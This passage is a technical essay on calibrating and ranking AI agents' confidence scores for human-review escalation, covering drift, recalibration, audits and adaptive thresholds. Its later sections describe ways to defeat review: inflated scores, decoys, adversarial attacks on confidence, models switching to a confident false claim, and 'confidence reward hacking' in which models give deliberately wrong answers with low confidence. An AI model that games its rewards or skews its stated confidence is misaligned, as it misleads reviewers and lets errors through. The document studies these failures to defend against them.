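EuroSCORE's values drifted while its ranking held up, which is what happens when risk changes by a similar factor for everyone. Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, call this level drift. In structural drift, the factors that predict the outcome change in relative importance. To tell the two apart, they fit a line to the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

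true log odds = a + b × predicted log odds

With pure level drift, the slope b is 1 and only the intercept a has changed. Adding a to every prediction corrects their values without changing their order. A slope far from 1 suggests that the old weights no longer apply.

One study used 25,344 admissions to Polish intensive care units between 2010 and 2020, repeatedly fitting a model to the earlier periods and applying it to the next one. The calibration slopes were between 0.99 and 1.19. In the last period, the model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die, and 40.5% did. The calibration intercept was −0.204, so recalibration multiplies every patient's predicted odds of death by 0.82. The AUROC in that period was 0.795, compared with 0.799 for a model fitted to all the data, so refitting would have improved the ranking of patients very little.

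The slope can miss structural drift, though. In the same data, 15 of 37 patient characteristics changed significantly in their relation to death, even after adjustment for the others. Such changes can partly cancel out, leaving the slope near 1. A slope other than 1 also doesn't by itself mean that the order is wrong, because any positive b keeps the order.

Giving an agent a new tool could easily cause structural drift, for example if the operator adds a calculator after a correctness model has learned that the agent is bad at arithmetic.

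| Type of answer | Answers | Score | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ups | 800 | 0.95 | 95% | 95% |
| Calculations | 200 | 0.75 | 75% | 98% |

Before the update, a quota of 200 reviews covers all the calculations and catches 50 of the 90 errors. After the update, the agent makes only 44 errors, but the same quota catches 4 of them, when choosing at random would catch about 9. Changing the intercept can't fix this. The operator has to retrain the correctness model or fit separate maps for the two types of answer.

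A model's ranking can depend almost entirely on such a feature. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that looked for hip fractures in X-rays and had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with similar characteristics whose X-rays also came from similar scanners and had similar priority, the AUROC fell to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. A hospital that replaced its scanners might have lost most of the model's ability to rank X-rays by fracture risk.

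### Old maps for language models

Language models are too new for a ten-year record, but researchers have tested recalibration maps outside the conditions they were fitted in. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied language-model judges, which read another model's answer and state the probability that it is correct. They fitted maps on one kind of task, such as maths problems, and applied them to another, such as summaries or computer code. The study covered 1,176 of these transfers, across 13 judges, eight kinds of task and two models writing the answers.

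The table covers the 448 main transfers. Temperature scaling here multiplies the log odds by one fitted number. Platt scaling also adds a second number, like the intercept above. A transfer counts as harmful if the Brier score is worse than with no recalibration.

| Map | Harmful when fitted on 24 answers from another task | Harmful when fitted on 16 answers from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
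| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

Afrin and Shihab contrast the 34% with the 9%, but part of that difference comes from the type of map. With temperature scaling in both cases, new labels reduce the harm rate only from 13% to 9%, and the intervals overlap. Platt scaling depends more on the task it was fitted to. In a fifth of the fits, its multiplier was almost zero, so the map gave nearly every answer the old task's average accuracy. An operator who has to keep using an old map is safer with temperature scaling, the simpler method.

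Old recalibration maps may do more harm as models improve. For four stronger judges, whose raw scores were already better, a Platt map fitted on another task did harm in 55% of transfers. All these tests used only 24 answers each, and a change of task is a harsher test of a map than most model updates.

Without new labels, no method can guarantee that it will repair a stale recalibration. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two scenarios in which the operator sees identical outputs and scores, but an output is correct 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any procedure must give the same estimate in both, so it is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

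Overall accuracy isn't enough to tell whether the old map still works, either. Suppose half the outputs score 0.25 and are right 25% of the time, and the other half score 0.75 and are right 75% of the time. If an update swaps those two rates, the agent is still right half the time, but every score is off by 0.5 and the order is reversed. In the study, the change in accuracy between tasks only weakly predicted the harm from Platt scaling (correlation 0.25, with an interval that includes zero). A formal test based on this change detected only 13% of bad maps, even with 1,024 labels per task. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend using scarce labels to fit a new map instead of testing the old one.

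A stale recalibration map can still be better than none. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), putting the input text in capital letters raised a model's ECE to 0.260. A map fitted on the original text lowered it to 0.169, and a new map lowered it to 0.116, so the old map provided 63% of the new map's improvement. For a fine-tuned version of the model, the old map provided only 38%.

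Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, tested changes to the model itself. Their method, CoCal, trains a small network to predict whether an answer is correct from the language model's internal activations, using answers the language model produces during its own training. They took versions of Qwen3-8B from three stages of training and applied the network from each stage to the other two. On maths problems, both the order of the confidence scores (AUROC 0.869 to 0.893) and their values (ECE 0.092 to 0.119) stayed close in quality to those of a network matched to the final version (AUROC 0.896, ECE 0.096).

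However, the three versions came from a single training run. The results were less consistent when Ni and colleagues applied the network to later versions trained by a method that makes the model reason about its own confidence. A commercial update may replace the whole model. Operators also can't use CoCal unless they can see the model's activations.

### Auditing the accepted outputs

All these repairs need graded outputs, but reviewers normally grade only what the policy sends them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) calls this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. In the earlier batch of 1,000 outputs, suppose an update raises the error rate from 1% to 3% among the 600 outputs accepted without review and leaves the 400 reviewed outputs unchanged. Reviewers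 still find 85 errors, but the number of errors that take effect rises from 6 to 18.

This affects the score both as a rank and as a value. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which estimates dollar totals from administrative texts, has people check only the texts that its confidence rule doesn't accept. In 3 of 30 tests with a 10% error limit, the rule accepted every text, so nobody checked anything and the margin of error came out as zero. The paper suggests also auditing a random sample of the accepted texts.

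Small audits can easily miss a threefold rise in errors. If the true error rate is 3%, the chance of finding at most one error in 100 audited outputs is

0.97¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 0.19

The audit would show an error rate of 1% or less about 19% of the time. To distinguish 1% from 3% with at most a 5% chance of a mistake either way, the operator needs about 520 audits. The operator would then conclude that the rate is 1% if there are nine or fewer errors, and 3% if there are ten or more. At 20 audits per working day, this takes more than five weeks, and the model may change again before then.

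*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) warns that guarantees for a fixed sample size may not hold if the results determine when the audit stops, as when someone checks the count every day and stops as soon as it looks good. It instead uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid however often someone looks, so an audit can safely end early.

Checking the ranking takes even more labels, because the test needs enough errors to compare with the correct outputs. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer group. At a 3% error rate, a random sample would need more than 3,300 outputs to include 100 errors.

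Labels from the reviewers' normal work can reduce the number of extra labels needed to recalibrate, if the operator weights them correctly. Suppose reviewers grade all 400 escalated outputs and a random 60 of the 600 accepted ones. Each of the 60 then counts as ten outputs, so the combined sample represents the whole batch. The estimate for accepted outputs is still rough, since a single error among the 60 counts as ten. The labels also have to record whether the agent's original output was correct, because grading outputs after reviewers have fixed them will make the escalated ones look much better than they were.

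### Correcting values as grades arrive

If grades arrive continuously, the operator can update the scores after each one instead of waiting for the next refit. In theory, feedback alone can make the values match the observed frequencies, even if the forecaster knows nothing about the subject. Foster and Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) by treating forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes.

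A forecaster who follows a fixed rule loses this game because the opponent can work out the next forecast, then make the output wrong whenever the stated probability of being correct is at least 0.5 and right otherwise. If the forecaster chooses partly at random, the opponent has to settle the outcome without knowing the exact forecast. Foster and Vohra show that the forecaster can then bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies in the long run.

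Ranking has no such guarantee. A forecaster can learn from feedback to assign every output a confidence equal to the overall accuracy, as agent A did in the first section. But to rank correct outputs above wrong ones, it must find a pattern that distinguishes them, and such a pattern may not exist.

Learning calibration from scratch takes many labels. According to *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026), the classic bound on the total calibration error over T forecasts grows in proportion to T^(2/3). The bound on the average error is therefore proportional to T^(-1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many labels. A forecaster who relied only on learning from scratch would also lose the original score's information about which outputs are better.

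Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, propose a method that keeps that information. It replaces each score with the share of earlier outputs with the same score that were correct. If 40 earlier outputs scored 0.95 and 30 of them were correct, the next output at 0.95 gets 0.75. They prove that the new scores' Brier score approaches the best that any relabelling of the old scores could achieve in hindsight, whatever the sequence of outcomes. With N different scores and t graded outputs, the difference is at most

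(N/t) × (ln(t/N) + 1)

For ten scores, this is 0.056 after 1,000 outputs and 0.008 after 10,000. If an agent is right 95% of the time, scoring every output 0.95 gives a Brier score of only 0.0475, so the guarantee is of little use for the first thousand outputs. It covers the worst case, and the actual difference will often be smaller.

The running average also reacts slowly to an update. Suppose 1,000 outputs scored 0.95 and 95% of them were correct, and then a new version is right only 80% of the time at that score. After another 100 graded outputs, the average is still 93.6%. Foster and Hart's proof works for any labels, not just numbers, so the operator can treat "0.95 from the new version" as a separate score and start counting again. This doubles N, so the same guarantee requires more grades.

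*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) uses only a recent window of data. It recalculates the accuracy at each level of confidence and sets the threshold at the lowest level that meets the target. If a higher level is less accurate than a lower one, it merges the two and doesn't act on either. This also protects against some structural drift, but a short window with few errors can produce such reversals by chance.

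### Adjusting the threshold instead

An operator who needs only a promised error rate can leave the scores alone and move the threshold. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this for prediction sets, which are ranges or lists of answers meant to include the true one with a chosen frequency. After each miss, their method makes the sets larger, and after each success, slightly smaller. For a review threshold τ, the same idea gives

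next τ = τ + γ × (error − α)

Here "error" is 1 if the latest output was wrong and the policy accepted it, and 0 otherwise. The target α is the share of all outputs that may be accepted errors, and γ is the step size. With α at 1% and γ at 0.01, an accepted error raises the threshold by 0.0099, and any other result lowers it by 0.0001.

If the threshold rises above 1, the policy accepts nothing, so no more errors get through and the threshold comes back down. It can therefore never exceed 1 + γ. Adding up all the steps, as Gibbs and Candès do in their proof, shows that after T outputs the average rate of accepted errors is at most

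α + (1 + γ − starting threshold) / (γ × T)

Starting from 0.95, this limit is 1.6% after 1,000 outputs and 1.06% after 10,000. It holds even if the model changes every week and the scores are meaningless, although with meaningless scores the policy would have to send nearly everything to review. But it applies only to the long-run average, so a month's average can stay within the limit even when a single day exceeds it. A larger γ makes the threshold react faster and swing more.

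Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on daily stock-market volatility with a target of 90%. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed method fell well short of the target during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed close. They chose the four stocks in their main comparison because the fixed method had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method worked well on all 12 they examined.

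Stock prices provide a label every day without human review, but the threshold rule would require checking every accepted output for errors. The operator can instead audit a random 10% of accepted outputs and count each error found as ten. The long-run limit then holds on average over the random choice of audits, with a slightly larger extra term. But each error found moves the threshold by about 0.1, so the operator would need a smaller γ, and the threshold would take longer to adapt.

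Users' reactions could provide some of the missing labels. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) developed a method that learns from ratings, such as a thumbs up or down, of the response the system selected. They prove that its total excess over the target error rate grows no faster than the square root of the number of responses, so the average excess shrinks towards zero. This approach would suit an agent whose users reliably notice its mistakes. If users approve wrong answers that look right, the method will learn a threshold that lets those answers through.

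## What can someone who wants to mislead the policy do to each reading?

Some people gain when an escalation policy makes mistakes. A customer may want an agent to approve an unjustified refund with high confidence, or a competitor may want to overload the review team with pointless work. The company running the agent may want to push certain applicants into a slow review without openly rejecting them. Training that rewards a model for stating high confidence can have similar effects, even if nobody intends harm.

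### Inflated scores, lifted errors and decoys

The table shows how three manipulations would affect the earlier batch of 1,000 outputs and its 91 errors, under a threshold of 0.95 or a quota of 400.

| Manipulation | Reviews at the threshold | Errors accepted at the threshold | Errors accepted with the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 6 | 6 |
| Every stated chance of error divided by ten | 0 | 91 | 6 |
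| The 85 errors below the threshold raised to 0.995 | 315 | 91 | about 90 |
| 400 harmless decoys added at 0.50 | 800 | 6 | 91 |

If someone inflates all the scores in the same way, 0.60 becomes 0.96 and every output clears the threshold. The quota still catches the same 85 errors because the order hasn't changed, but a stored cut-off wouldn't have this protection.

Raising the scores of only the wrong outputs defeats both policies. The threshold sends 315 correct outputs to review and no wrong ones. The quota sends the same 315 plus 85 of the outputs scored 0.99, and those 85 include about one error. With the usual costs of 1 for a review and 20 for an error, both policies cost more than reviewing nothing.

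Decoys are requests that the agent handles correctly but with low confidence. They fill the fixed quota of 400 reviews, so every real error gets through. The threshold still catches 85 errors, but the workload doubles. If the team can check only 400 outputs and starts with the lowest scores, it will review only decoys, as it would under the quota. A quota of 40% of all outputs would do better because it would grow to 560 reviews. That would leave 160 for real outputs, and 30 errors would get through.

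### Damaging the order without changing the answers

An outsider can spoil a confidence ranking without reducing the model's accuracy. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) did this to image classifiers in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. They made tiny changes to photographs that left the classifier's answers the same but raised its confidence in wrong answers and lowered it in correct ones.

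An attack left one classifier's accuracy at 77.7% but raised its average error rate over all levels of coverage from 6.9% to 30.1% when the attacker had no access to the model's workings, and to 55.3% with full access. Ranking the outputs at random would give the overall error rate, e = 22.3%. A perfectly reversed ranking would give e − e × ln(e), or 55.8%, so the attack with full access reversed the ranking almost completely.

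Another classifier was trained to set aside its doubtful cases, about 35% of the images. The error rate on the rest rose from 0.12% to about 8%. Setting aside images at random would have given an error rate of only 5.2%.

In Galil and El-Yaniv's example, a lender approves the applicants its model is most confident about. An attacker trying to ruin the lender could raise the model's confidence in people who will default, and the lender would notice nothing unusual if it monitored only accuracy. The attacker normally has to know which answers are wrong, which limits large attacks. But an attacker who only wants more approvals could raise confidence in every approval, right or wrong.

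Ordinary adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep its answers correct on manipulated inputs, gave little protection. Averaging five networks helped somewhat. In comparable tests where the attacker had no access to the model, the average error rate rose to 38% for the five averaged networks and 46% for a single network of the same type.

Language models have a related weakness. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found that changes that preserve a prompt's meaning can lower stated confidence, and that most of the common defences didn't help or made matters worse. An attacker can create a decoy just by lowering the model's confidence in a correct answer.

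### How far a confident false claim moves a model

A person can also influence a model just by sounding like an expert. Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, once normally and once with a supposed expert's claim that a particular wrong option was correct. They calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the four options. The table shows the results for six OpenAI models.

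| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the claim | Switched to the claimed answer | Change in confidence, correct option | Change in confidence, claimed option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57% | 29% | 48% | −0.25 | +0.43 |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 18% | 71% | −0.51 | +0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 71% | 8% | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 76% | 4% | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 62% | 35% | 42% | −0.23 | +0.35 |
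| GPT-5 | 92% | 93% | 1% | not available | not available |

The claim raised GPT-4's confidence in wrong answers, much as in the example above. The model's confidence averaged 95% in the wrong answers it adopted and 87% in its correct answers. If only some customers made such claims, the wrong answers would tend to rank above the correct ones, and no order-preserving recalibration could fix that.

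Later full-size models were much more resistant, but GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from the GPT-4.1 generation, was not. An operator who switches to a cheaper model could therefore bring the problem back.

The paper mainly measures how often a model gives the claimed answer, which was 80% for GPT-4 and 4% for GPT-5. These rates include questions where the model had already chosen that wrong answer by itself. GPT-5 had done so in 35 of its 47 cases, so the claim changed its answer only 12 times. The confidence figures are only roughly comparable between models, because the team flattened some models' probabilities more than others'. The test used a single claim per question, and someone who argues with an agent over several messages might succeed more often.

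### An operator who makes a model falsely uncertain

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them openly could attract regulators, so the lender makes its model uncertain about them and sends them into a long review that many will abandon. The paper contrasts this with 2023 work by Lorenz and colleagues, in which outsiders force many cases into costly human review.

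An experiment on loan data showed that an operator can train a model to be less confident about a chosen group without making it less accurate. The group was people under 35 with low credit scores seeking home improvement loans, about 2% of applicants. Accuracy for this group was 93.6% before the training and 93.7% after, but the model's confidence fell sharply. Either policy would then send these applicants to review, and under a quota they would also displace cases that needed checking.

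Calibration can expose the manipulation, since a model that is right 94% of the time shouldn't report much lower confidence. The proposed audit works as follows:

1. The auditor supplies cases with known answers.
2. The operator commits to one model and runs it on these cases.
3. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, shows that the scores came from that model without revealing how it works.
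4. The check groups the cases by score and fails if average confidence and accuracy differ by more than a set tolerance in any group.

The ranking alone can't provide this evidence, because an applicant's low rank shows only that the model gave other people higher scores. If the lender lowered everyone's score in the same way, the ranking would be as good as before. Only comparing the values with actual accuracy would show that the model was understating its confidence.

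Checking each score range matters because the overall ECE can rise only slightly when the target group is small. On the loan data, the ECE rose from 0.009 to 0.029, while the gap in the affected score range was 0.11. In an experiment on photographs, the target was images of willow trees, which made up 1% of the data. Moving 1% of scores can change the ECE by at most 0.02, but the ECE rose by 0.12. Most of that rise must have come from other images whose scores the training also changed. A more careful operator might reduce this side effect and so leave less evidence of the manipulation.

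The audit can miss the manipulation if the auditor's data contain too few people from the target group. It also can't show whether miscalibration is deliberate or comes from an honest mistake or a stale recalibration map, so a failed check is a reason to investigate rather than proof of guilt. Lowering confidence slightly is harder to detect, but it also makes it harder for the operator to separate the target group from everyone else.

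Computing time is another limit. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model but an estimated 333 seconds per image for a mid-sized image classifier. At that rate, a thousand images would take almost four days, and current language models are far larger.

### Training that rewards high confidence

Many developers train language models with a reward model, which scores responses by how likely people are to prefer them. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared identical responses with different confidence scores attached. The reward models consistently gave higher scores to the versions with higher confidence, regardless of the response's quality.

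Training that rewards only correct answers can have a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), it raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition maths from about 0.88 to above 0.98, so a 0.95 threshold set beforehand would accept far more answers. The variance in confidence also fell, from 0.006 to about 0.001. Narrower gaps between scores don't change their order by themselves, but they produce more ties when scores are whole percentages.

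*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging authors' ages. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when they were wrong. But average confidence differed reliably between models, so a queue that ranked their combined answers by confidence would mostly sort them by model. This was one unusual task, and the result doesn't show that training was the cause.

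Developers can reward calibration directly, but this may make the confidence values more accurate without improving how they rank outputs. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that included the Brier score. ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise. On a harder set of maths problems, accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

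Their explanation is that the model rarely tries low confidence values, so it gets little feedback about them. The training pressure on each value is

share of attempts with that value × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being correct. Stating 0.3 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.57 for stating 0.9. If the model states 0.3 in half its attempts and 0.9 in the rest, the pressure towards 0.3 is 0.09. If it states 0.3 only 1% of the time, the pressure is about 0.0036, about 25 times weaker.

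Wang and colleagues therefore first train the model on examples covering a wide range of confidence values. Each example's target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of that answer (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, its correct answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. This improved calibration and ranking across five training methods and kept accuracy about the same. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after training that penalised overconfident errors, the model was usually uncertain when it was wrong. But *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that two methods that explicitly train calibration still gave correct and wrong answers the same few confidence values.

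A badly designed calibration reward can even make it profitable to answer wrongly. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. Suppose a correct answer with confidence c earns 1 − k(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −kc², where k sets the weight on calibration. A model with probability p of being right does best by stating p, which gives an expected reward of

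p − k × p × (1 − p)

With k = 1, the expected reward is p², which always rises with the chance of being right. With k = 3, a deliberately wrong answer given with almost no confidence gets a higher reward whenever p is below two thirds. At p = 0.5, for example, the wrong answer gets about 0, while the expected reward for trying to answer correctly is −0.25.

Tan and colleagues found that models can give deliberately wrong answers with low confidence on practical datasets when the reward allows it, and that rewards designed to rule this out were resistant. An operator couldn't detect the behaviour from calibration or AUROC, because it makes both look excellent while giving reviewers more errors to correct.

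### Limiting the damage from outsiders

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, build on Galil and El-Yaniv's work by calculating how bad calibration could get. They use classifiers that guarantee the same answer, with a confidence between l and u, as long as nobody changes the image by more than a set distance. The Brier score is at its worst when every correct answer has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong one its highest:

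worst Brier score = (1/N) × [Σ over correct answers (1 − l)² + Σ over wrong answers u²]

For example, a correct answer with a confidence of 0.90 and a range from 0.80 to 0.95 normally contributes 0.01 to the sum, and at most 0.04 under attack.

A literal escalation policy could also use these ranges, accepting an output only if the bottom of its range clears the threshold. For an ordinal policy, the order of two outputs is guaranteed if their ranges don't overlap. Wider ranges are less useful to both policies, because the literal policy sends more outputs to review and the ordinal policy has fewer pairs with a guaranteed order.

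The guarantees weaken quickly as the attacker is allowed larger changes. On small photographs, the worst-case expected calibration error (ECE) was 10.9% when the attacker could change an image by a distance of up to 0.05, and 56.4% when the limit was 1. Training on examples designed to disrupt calibration lowered the 56.4% to 47.1%, but had only marginal effects on ImageNet. The ECE figures come from a numerical search, so the true worst case could be higher. The method also measures an attack by how much it changes pixel values, and a reworded email has no direct equivalent.

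Other defences protect the choice of reviewer. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025), Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues studied learning to defer with several experts. An outsider could alter inputs to send cases to a weak expert, or to an associate who earns a fee per case. Their defence trains the system so that small changes to an input have little effect on which expert it chooses.

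On photographs in 100 classes, an attack reduced a standard system's accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2% and the robust system's from 67.0% to 49.8%. The robust system is 5.8 points less accurate when nobody attacks, and has the higher average accuracy only if more than about 15% of inputs are manipulated. Below that rate, an operator might still prefer it if errors on manipulated inputs do more harm. Its theoretical guarantees cover only small changes to the input.

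A simpler defence against decoys is to limit how much of the quota one source can use. If all 400 decoys in the earlier example come from one customer account, and each account is limited to 20 reviews, the team has 380 reviews left for the real outputs, and 8 errors get through instead of 91. Outputs above the limit should wait for a reviewer, because accepting them automatically would let that customer avoid review. The limit fails if one person can easily open 20 accounts, and it can delay honest customers who send many difficult requests.

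Random audits work against both inflated scores and lifted errors, because changing an output's score doesn't affect its chance of being audited. When the 85 errors are lifted past the threshold, 13% of accepted outputs are wrong instead of 1%, so an audit of 50 would find about seven errors on average. Audits are much weaker against a single valuable fraud. If the operator audits 5% of accepted outputs, a manipulated refund has a 95% chance of not being audited, so refunds large enough to matter need review whatever their score.
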